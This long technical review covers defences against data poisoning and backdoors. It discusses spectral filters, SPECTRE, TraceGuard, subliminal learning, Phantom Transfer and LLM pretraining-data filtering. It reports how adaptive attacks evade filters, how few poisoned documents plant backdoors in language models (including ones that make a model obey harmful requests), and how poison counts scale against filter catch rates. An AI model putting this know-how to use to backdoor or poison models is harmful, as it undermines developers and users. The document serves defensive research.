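The proof depends on how much variance the poison adds. A group whose average is Δ from that of the rest adds ε(1−ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If poison makes up 5% of the class and the condition only just holds, the averages are about 11σ apart and the added variance is 5.7σ². This is more than the natural variance in any direction, so v must point roughly along that line. If poison makes up 1%, the averages must be about 24σ apart, so a smaller attack is harder to detect unless its representations are more extreme.

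On CIFAR-10, the filter removed all the poison in nine of the 16 runs that Tran and colleagues highlighted, each of which had 250 or 500 poison images. After retraining, the networks in all 16 runs gave the attacker's label to triggered images at most 0.8 percentage points more often than clean networks did. In one run, 57 of 250 poison images survived the filter, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. A filter can evidently miss some poison and still remove the backdoor, if too little remains for the network to learn it.

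### What robust covariance added

Filtering by spectral score can miss a weaker or more varied attack. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested the method on truck images that had a changed pixel and were labeled "deer". With 500 poison images, filtering cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate only fell from 89% to 88%. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83% because the filter deleted clean deer images and left the poison.

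This method can miss the poison because v may point along ordinary variation in the clean data. Suppose the clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because the backgrounds differ, and 0.5 in another. An attacker adds 250 poison images to 5,000 clean ones, and the poison representations differ from the clean ones by 5 in the second direction only. The variance is then about 100 in the first direction and 1.4 in the second, so v points along the first, and the score doesn't separate the poison from the clean images.

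SPECTRE's remedy is whitening, which rescales the representations so that clean points vary equally in every direction:

$$\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(h_i-\hat\mu)$$

Here h_i is an example's representation, and μ̂ and Σ̂ estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data. The covariance measures how much the data vary in each direction. In the example, whitening puts the poison 10 standard deviations from the clean average, in a direction where nothing else is unusual.

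The defender has to estimate Σ̂ without knowing which points are clean. Whitening with the covariance of all the points would give every direction the same variance, including the poison's, so the poison wouldn't stand out. Hayase and colleagues therefore used a robust estimator, which a small share of corrupted points can barely influence. Such estimators need many examples, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class for representations of 4,096 numbers, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to far fewer dimensions, choosing the number automatically. After whitening, it scores each point by combining its overall distance from the centre with its distance along the directions with the most remaining variance.

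Hayase and colleagues also tested SPECTRE with parts removed. The periodic attacks in the table add a faint striped pattern to the images.

| Attack | Poison images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

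Across nine versions of the pixel attack, SPECTRE left no backdoor with a success rate above 0.2%, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed around 93%. It also removed every poison image in nine clean-label tests, while the plain spectral filter missed most or all of the poison in seven of them. SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how much poison there is. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave the robust covariance step its first theoretical justification, in a simplified setting. However, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found SPECTRE unreliable on small synthetic datasets that stand in for much larger ones.

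### Poison that does not separate

All of these filters depend on what Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call the latent separability assumption, which is that the representations of clean and poison points form separate clusters in a poisoned class, while a clean class forms just one. A test in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already raised doubts about this. The spectral filter found no poison for most pairs of classes, although it was given the poisoned class to search and 100 of the 800 images there were poison. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack, since a backdoor may otherwise be indistinguishable from a natural feature.

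Qi and colleagues confirmed that six existing attacks produced separate clusters of poisoned and clean images, then asked whether this was inevitable. They designed two attacks that forced the network to combine the trigger with the picture's ordinary content, because the trigger alone was not enough to fit the poisoned images. This brought the representations of poisoned and clean images much closer together. The attacker controlled only some of the data and had no influence over training.

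They tested four filters on CIFAR-10, including SCAn, another filter that analyses clusters of representations. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set. The table compares the two adaptive attacks with an ordinary one that stamps a small patch on each image. Each cell gives the share of the mislabelled images that the filter removed, followed by the attack's success rate after retraining.

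| Filter | Ordinary patch | Adaptive blended trigger | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9% | – / 76.5% | – / 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% / 1.3% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 78.2% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0.8% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 0% / 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from each of the six older attacks. Robust statistics make a faint separation between poisoned and clean examples easier to detect, but they don't help when there is no separation.

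The blended attack was harder to detect but succeeded only 76.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary version. It also became less stealthy as the number of poison images approached 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Poison and clean images still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues drew the best dividing line using their knowledge of which images were poison. A defender doesn't have that knowledge, so the remaining difference is more a reason to look for better filters than a defence in itself.

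### Replies to the adaptive attacks

Researchers still use the older filters. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral score to models of program code. But newer defences have more often come with tests against attackers who know how the defences work.

One response is to compare the suspect network's predictions with those of a second network. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a published network that encodes images and text so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists of numbers. When the attacker borrowed ideas from Qi and colleagues, many poison images got past the filter, but most of these had a weak trigger. The filter caught most of the images with a strong trigger. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*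 (2025) tries to separate the backdoor's signal from the features that properly belong to a class. It reports strong results against the blended attack of Qi and colleagues and against a variant designed to defeat the new method.

Attackers may also find it harder to evade defences when they don't control training, as Chen and colleagues suspected in 2018. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested an attack that optimized poisoned images to have features resembling those of clean images. A defence that keeps the data but changes the training cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 1.9%. The paper's explanation is that this kind of stealth transfers poorly to a network that someone else trains without the attacker's objectives. The attack was rather conspicuous, since it left the undefended network with only 76% accuracy on ordinary images, so a subtler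 one would be a harder test.

### TraceGuard

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026), a filter for collections that pair images with text, works without training the suspect model. Its design starts from what poison must do rather than how it looks. A few poison examples can redirect a model only if they push it the same way. Li and colleagues argue that such examples tend to share something visible across the collection, such as a repeated phrase, and that an attacker who removes the shared pattern should weaken the attack.

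TraceGuard encodes every image and text with a fixed copy of CLIP and computes six features. One of them finds the k = 10 images most similar to an example's image and measures how well the example's text agrees with theirs:

$$S(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N(i)}\langle e(y_i),\,e(y_j)\rangle$$

Here e(y) is the encoding of a text, N(i) is the set of neighbouring images, and the angle brackets measure similarity. Suppose an attacker attaches captions about one brand of lamp to photographs of many different scenes. A poisoned beach photograph will have neighbours with captions about sand and sea, so its S will be low. The other features include the same measure with images and text swapped, the frequency of an example's most repeated phrase, and the increase in S when a phrase is deleted.

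No single feature exposes every attack, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in their top 10%. For a candidate set containing a fraction p of the data, the contrast c is the average count inside the set minus the average outside. The filter picks the p that maximizes p(c − 2), provided c is at least 1. A set with 5% of the data and a contrast of 4 scores 0.10, so it beats a set with 10% of the data and a contrast of 2.8, which scores 0.08. TraceGuard then checks whether the suspicious examples share uncommon phrases, and may switch to removing every example that contains them. Unlike spectral signatures and SPECTRE, it doesn't require the defender to guess the amount of poison.

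Over 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After models were trained on the filtered data, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 configurations, although in at least one of them the attack had barely worked before filtering. Catching most of the poison did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate check, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of it left 1.6%.

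Li and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against an attacker with full knowledge of the filter. In two of the attacks, TraceGuard still found every poison example after the attacker reworded them. When the attacker altered both images and wording in one of these, detection fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any defence also fell, from 87% to 8%. This fits the argument that hiding the shared pattern weakens the attack. But in another attack, which is a counterexample, using just two alternative phrasings cut detection to 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

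TraceGuard also removes clean data. If no set has enough contrast, it falls back on the smallest fraction it considers, so it removed 5% to 10% of the data in collections that contained no poison, and 20% in one assembled from several sources. Adapting the amount it removes helped with heavy poisoning. At 20% poison, one attack succeeded 4% of the time against TraceGuard and 98% of the time against a filter that always removed 5%. But TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tried. The attack that Carlini and colleagues simulated on LAION-400M needed far less than 5% poison.

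## Harmful data that look like ordinary data

Most of the filters described so far missed some kinds of poison, which is evidence against premise 3 of the GIGO argument, that a filter can tell garbage from good data. But these are failures of particular filters, and people who call poison undetectable often make a stronger claim.

Researchers who call poisoned data undetectable may mean that the data don't contain the information needed to find the poison, so no filter could find it from the data alone, however long it ran. A defender would then need outside information, such as who supplied each example. Or they may mean that the information is there but no efficient method can extract it, just as an encrypted file contains a message that nobody can read without the key. If a filter has merely missed the poison, the defender can still look for a better one. These claims need different evidence,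 and papers don't always distinguish them.

### Poison that a person would approve

Clean-label poison seems the obvious candidate for garbage that nobody can recognize. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) slightly altered a photograph of a dog. A person would still call it a dog, but a network represented it almost the same way as one particular photograph of a fish. When the network learned to label the altered picture "dog", it tended to label the fish "dog" too.

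Shafahi and colleagues took a published network and retrained only its last layer, on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus a single poison image. They did this 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so a test such as RONI, which looks for a drop in accuracy, would not detect the attack. The perfect success rate depended on the last layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than images to fit (1,801), which let it fit them all exactly. When they retrained every layer of a different network, one poison image was no longer enough. With about 50 poison images per target, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

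Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a filter that uses the similarity the attack creates between an altered image and images of another class. If a network represents a frog like an aeroplane, the frog has aeroplanes for neighbours. The filter finds the k training images whose representations are closest to a given image's, and discards the image unless its label is the most common among them. Suppose an attacker surrounds one aeroplane with five altered frogs. The 11 nearest neighbours of each frog include at most four other altered frogs, so the real aeroplanes around it outnumber them and the filter discards it. The defender doesn't need to know exactly how many poison images there are, as long as k is more than twice that number.

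The filter removed 799 of 800 poison images from the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, along with 0.6% of the clean images. Against a later attack, it removed all 510 poison images and 4.3% of the clean ones. No attack succeeded after filtering. A sphere filter that used the same representations did nearly as well on the later attack but removed only 395 of the 800 poison images from the earlier one.

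A filter can therefore catch poisoned images even when their labels look correct to a person. But the attackers in these tests were not trying to evade this filter, and Peri and colleagues warn that it may work less well if the poison doesn't sit among images of another class. The filter also benefited from a network already trained on clean data. Shafahi and colleagues found that when all the layers train on the poison, the early layers adjust until the poison image sits among images that share its label. The filter might therefore miss the altered frog if the defender's only network has trained on the suspect data.

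### When a backdoor is also a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* added computer-generated hats to some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these images became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The hat was a trigger, but the labels were correct and cats do sometimes wear hats, so the example supports the case that every filter has a limit.

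An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers can similarly make a CIFAR-10 network classify an image as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in networks trained on clean data.

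Two datasets could contain identical photographs of cats in costumes, one set taken by cat owners and the other made by an attacker with editing software. A filter that has access only to the files must classify both datasets the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them, however much computing power it has. Real attacks are rarely this perfect, but the example shows that a filter can separate backdoors from natural features only by assuming something about one or the other.

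The limit applies to telling an attack from an accident, which a defender may not need to do. Someone who doesn't want a model to associate hats with the label "cat" has reason to remove the association whether or not an attacker caused it.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* sorts existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | How a defender uses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poison and clean points have separate representations | Look for a separate group within a class | The attacker makes the representations overlap |
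| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | Search for triggers of that form | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data | Discard examples that don't help with the rest | Clean-label poison can help |
| Useful features appear in more examples than an attacker can poison | Prevent small groups of examples from deciding a prediction | Some useful features are rare |

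The paper proposes a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is anything an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with the feature, when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

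$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

Adding one more photograph with a red square and the attacker's label to the training data can change a model a lot, while adding one more photograph containing grass changes little because the model has already seen plenty of grass. In a successful backdoor attack, the trigger has no effect without poison and controls the model's output when all the poison is present, so at some point in between, adding one more poisoned example must have a strong effect. If another feature had a stronger effect, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one instead.

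The researchers measured a feature's strength without knowing the feature by training 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recording how the presence of each training image affected the predictions for every other. They looked for a group of images that strongly supported one another. If the backdoor is the strongest feature and the measurements are accurate enough, the best such group is provably the set of poisoned images. Finding that group exactly is computationally hard in general, so they used an approximate search and usually removed the top-scoring 10% of images.

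In eight tests, the trigger cut the undefended networks' accuracy to between 11% and 76%. Filtering raised accuracy on images with the trigger to between 83% and 85%, but lowered it on ordinary images by roughly two to three percentage points. An earlier defence, which assumes that poison doesn't help on clean data, did slightly better in six tests but worse in the two with the simplest clean-label attack.

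The new assumption can fail too. In one test, poison made up 5% of the data, and even a random half of the training set contained more than enough to teach the backdoor. Adding one more poison image changed nothing, so the backdoor's measured strength was about zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random 30% samples instead, but they knew how much poison there was. A defender who didn't know would have to try several sample sizes, and training 100,000 networks is not feasible when the model is large.

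In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study a defender who knows all the possible triggers, meaning the changes that the attacker might make to an input. They prove that, under some further assumptions, training against all of those changes reveals whether the data contain a backdoor, if there is enough poison. They also prove that, under these assumptions, an algorithm for finding the poison would more or less give an algorithm for learning a model that resists it, and vice versa.

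### Traits hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that have no apparent connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives a typical case. A language model, the teacher, is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A second model, the student, trains only on the numbers. When asked afterwards about its favourite animal, the student may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

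*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the original study. Cloud and colleagues filtered explicit references to the animal out of the teacher's output, so an inspector would have found only numbers. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both began with the same random weights. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested the simple precaution of not training a model on text from its close relatives.

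Tang and colleagues found that unrelated models are not completely safe. They used small language models, many with 160 million parameters. For each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers, they trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

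| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The shares come from many combinations of training settings, so they are better for comparing the rows than for predicting how often transfer will happen. The effect was much weaker between more distant models, but it did not disappear.

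Some traits also pass on more easily than others. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer. Steering the model's internal activity could not produce those preferences either, and the paper argues that the student in effect learns the same kind of shift in activity from the numbers.

An experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that a filter could find the signal, at least for some models. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 lists that the teacher wrote, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the new lists, neither the order of the numbers nor the question before them carried any information. Students trained on the new lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference they got from the original lists in one family of models, and 5% to 36%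 in another.

At least part of the signal was therefore in how often each number appeared. A defender with comparable lists from an unbiased teacher could notice that some numbers were too common. But the defender wouldn't know that the difference meant "elephant", or which lists to delete, since every list is an ordinary list of numbers. As with the 30 points that all leaned the same way, the evidence is only in the collection as a whole.

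The explanation remains disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that saves computation by adjusting only a small add-on to the model, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that earlier studies destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers within the lists or by paraphrasing, which is hard to explain by frequencies alone. A defence that rewrites the data might work against some versions of the effect but not others.

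### Phantom Transfer from the defender's side

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) put such defences to a practical test. Its poison consists of short, harmless-looking answers to everyday requests, and a model trained on them becomes noticeably fond of a chosen subject. The paper used four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) and measured success by asking the model 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counting how often it named the subject. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named it.

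They tested six defences that act on the data. In the "basic" setting, the defender looks for poison but doesn't know the method or the subject. In the "oracle" setting, the defender knows both, which is far more than a real defender would. The table shows how much poison each defence removed, and how often two OpenAI models named the subject after training on the remaining data, averaged over the four subjects.

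| Defence | Poison removed | GPT-4.1 names the subject | GPT-4.1 Mini names the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of examples at random (for comparison) | 10% | 57% | 60% |
| Remove examples with unusually frequent words, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 56% | 63% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the dataset, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 60% | 61% |
| Remove what a language-model judge finds suspicious, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 59% | 54% |
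| The same, with a full description of the attack, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 52% | 50% |
| Have another model paraphrase every answer | None | 39% | 33% |

The filters flagged about the same share of poisoned data as of clean data, so they did little better than guessing. Paraphrasing was the most effective defense. Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal, which seems too harsh, since it nearly halved the attack's success rate on the smaller model. But it did not stop the attack, and when the subject was the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 Mini named it more often after paraphrasing, 52% of the time instead of 36%.

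The defences did work against some attacks. The basic versions of both filters caught every example in a standard backdoor attack that uses a conspicuous trigger word. The judge with full knowledge also caught two subtler attacks that spread a trait through innocent-looking facts, but the word-frequency filter missed one of the two.

Five other defences did little better on GPT-4.1 Mini. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and a general-purpose outlier detector all left attack success rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth defence was a classifier trained on examples of the poison for the same four subjects. After it filtered the data, the model never named Stalin but still named the other subjects 34% to 56% of the time.

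The experiments by Draganov and colleagues support a narrower conclusion than the claim in their summary that even a defender who knows exactly how the poison entered the data "cannot filter it out".

Activation clustering and the spectral filters look for a minority that differs from a clean majority, but in the main tests every training example was poison. These methods also normally use representations from the network that trained on the suspect data, whereas the group used a general-purpose text encoder. The poison had already passed screening by keywords and a language-model judge, so similar filters were bound to find little. The trained classifier, which had to choose among five kinds of data, was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the data did contain a weak signal.

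*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this reading, reporting results consistent with the idea that faint traces of meaning in the text, too subtle for the filters, carry the preference from one model family to another. Draganov and colleagues also suspect that models share associations between ways of writing and particular subjects, which would help explain why paraphrasing didn't remove the effect. A better detector could in principle learn to recognize those associations.

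The attack is also less suited to someone who can slip only a few examples into a large collection, because its strength depended on the poison's share of the data. For example, 2,000 poison examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. A backdoor version, in which the model favours Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan, used a training set that was half poison. The attack is therefore a danger mainly when one supplier provides much or all of a training set, and mixing in trusted data should weaken it.

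Testing the finished model helped detect the simple version of the attack. When Draganov and colleagues asked trained models directly about their preferences, a judge noticed something wrong in every case, compared with 30% of cases for a clean model. The same questions worked much worse on the backdoored models, as expected, since they didn't contain the trigger. The group did not formally test whether people could spot the poison, and their results cover only datasets of short answers. Training costs also limited how many runs they could use to check their figures.

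### What the cryptographic result proves

People usually cite *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) as proof that no efficient method can find a backdoor. The attacker in the paper trains the model rather than poisoning its data. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

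One of the paper's results applies to any model and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature checker into the model, so that a valid signature hidden in an application switches the model's answer. Unless somebody can break the signatures, a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers has no feasible way to find even one application on which the altered model and the original give different answers. The proof doesn't cover a bank that looks inside the model, where it might notice the checker.

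The other main result covers a bank with full access to a simple kind of network, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed and only the last layer is trained. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Neither proof extends to networks in which every layer is trained, as in most modern systems, and they call the result a proof of concept.

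A filter could not stop this second kind of backdoor because the training data are clean. The result shows that good data don't guarantee a good model, not that bad data can hide among good data. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore discuss remedies that apply to how the model is trained and used. For example, the company could prove that it ran the agreed computation with random numbers it did not choose.

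They doubted that data poisoning could achieve the same secrecy, because the success of spectral defences suggested to them that backdoors planted through data "likely fail to be undetectable". Qi and colleagues have since weakened that argument by designing attacks that got past those defences, but getting past four known filters doesn't show that an attack could get past every efficient one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a more general argument in the defender's favor. It considers attacks in which the attacker's secret rule enters training only through the labels, and a defender who knows the rest of the training procedure and can rerun it. The intuition is probably that a network can pick up only rules that are learnable from examples, and cryptographers design signatures so that nobody can learn to forge them that way. If so, a poisoned dataset cannot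 plant a signature checker as a dishonest company can. Even if a defender could learn the rule, they would still need a filter that removes it.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) argues that making a backdoor harder to detect also makes it easier to remove. Its repair method used trusted data equal in size to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

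Trusted data may be the most useful thing a defender can add. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives a test with a guaranteed detection rate however the attacker chooses the poison, provided the defender has some clean data for comparison. In its experiments, a practical version also worked on subtle clean-label attacks. How much clean data the test needs is an open question, as is whether some attacks are impossible to detect without any. The example of cats in hats suggests that some are, because a defender with no other photographs cannot know how often cats wear hats.

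## Sanitizing the training data of large language models

Trusted data are especially scarce in the pretraining of large language models, which learn mostly from web pages written by strangers. Developers discard most of the pages they collect, but nearly all of this filtering targets other problems, such as spam, rather than poison.

### From web pages to training text

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, documents one such pipeline in detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, collected up to the end of 2024, and extracted the readable text from each page's code. They then did the following:

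1. They removed pages from known spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages that were not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents.
2. They removed exact copies, near-identical copies, and long passages that recurred across documents. This left 9.7 billion.
3. They sorted these documents into 24 topics, with 20 quality tiers in each, and drew more heavily on the better tiers.

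The finished mixture contained 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers and code. Roughly one in 80 of the original web documents contributed to it.

A small classifier assigns the quality score. It was trained mainly on helpful answers and chatbot conversations as good examples, with ordinary web text as bad examples, so a page scores well if it reads like a helpful answer. None of these steps checks whether a page is true, and only the list of banned sites depends on who wrote it, so a fluent but false page would probably score well.

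Removing copies hinders an attacker who posts one long passage thousands of times, because the second step may keep only one copy. But it only deletes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (about 80 words), so short messages can get through, as can long ones that differ from each other.

Every threshold in such a pipeline also removes some good text. Beam's developers started with 245 billion web pages and found that the usual rule-based filters, at their usual settings, removed a lot of high-quality technical writing (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). They therefore separated technical sites early and filtered them less strictly, and they applied no quality classifier to mathematical pages. This saves good pages, but it presumably also helps an attacker who can make a page look like mathematics.

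### Filtering out knowledge

Other filters remove toxic or dangerous content, and the simplest use word lists. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a mainly German language model for phones, mentions an optional bad-words filter in the pipeline used to build C4, an earlier web collection.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every pretraining document that contained enough of these terms to be flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. A weaker version used a second classifier on the data for the last stage of training, and kept flagged documents that were classified as harmless.

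The group trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous texts, more than ten times as many as models with existing safeguards added after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

This kind of filter has two advantages over a filter for poison. First, O'Brien and colleagues knew the subject they wanted to remove, so they could discard accurate, well-meant documents along with the rest. A defender against poison doesn't know the subject. Second, their filter could probably miss some documents without much harm, since a few stray documents are unlikely to teach a model much virology. Recent experiments suggest that a few hundred missed poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

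### A few hundred documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, poisoning a model trained on trillions of tokens would take billions of poisoned tokens, so attacks would become less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

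"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes experiments on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text. Three runs of each setting produced 72 models.

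Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, in that order, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well on both.

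The group then tested a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5%, by resuming the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poison examples the model had seen, although the attack needed more of them when they were packed densely together. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, gave a similar result. In those tests the backdoor made a model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the amount of poison needed.

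Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. There is probably also a simpler reason, which is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents. In the earlier example of 100 labelled inputs, the attacker had to outnumber the correct labels, so more clean data meant that the attacker needed more poison. Here, there are no correct examples of the trigger to outnumber, however many clean documents are added.

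The near-constant finding, however, covers only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, or whether complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents. They also mixed the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas an ordinary quality filter might well reject a document that ends in hundreds of random tokens.

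*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out actions as well as write text, survived three kinds of clean training after pretraining. The poisoned documents made up a tiny fraction of the corpus. They stated the link between the trigger and the harmful action as a fact, so a check for gibberish would presumably not catch them.

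### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose that k poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and that an attacker gets m of them into the raw data. To stop the attack, the filter must catch more than m − k of them, so the share it catches, r, must satisfy

$$r>1-\frac{k}{m}.$$

This condition does not depend on the size of the corpus. If an attack instead needed a fixed percentage of the data, a developer could dilute the poison by collecting more clean text.

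The condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the experiments by Souly and colleagues do not determine k exactly. An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked and one with 100 failed, so a cautious defender would leave no more than 100 in the training data.

| Poisoned documents planted | Share to catch, to leave fewer than 250 | Share to catch, to leave at most 100 |
|---|---|---|
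| 250 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75.1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

If an attack needs k poisoned documents, a filter that catches a fixed share r of them forces the attacker to plant k/(1 − r). Catching 90% raises the number from 250 to 2,500. That adds considerable work for someone who must post each document by hand, but much less for someone with a program that posts them.

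This doesn't contradict the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues, which multiply ε by the worst loss inside the feasible set and so are close to zero when ε is tiny. Those certificates bound a model's average loss on clean data, and a backdoor barely changes that average.

The filter must also avoid discarding too much clean text. The web pool in *Olmo 3* holds about 9.67 billion documents after deduplication, averaging about 840 tokens each. If 250 of them were poisoned, a filter that caught every one could still discard far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

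| Clean documents wrongly discarded | Number of documents | Tokens | Clean documents lost per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 million | 81 billion | 387,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.7 million | 8.1 billion | 39,000 |
| 0.01% | 967,000 | 0.8 billion | 3,900 |

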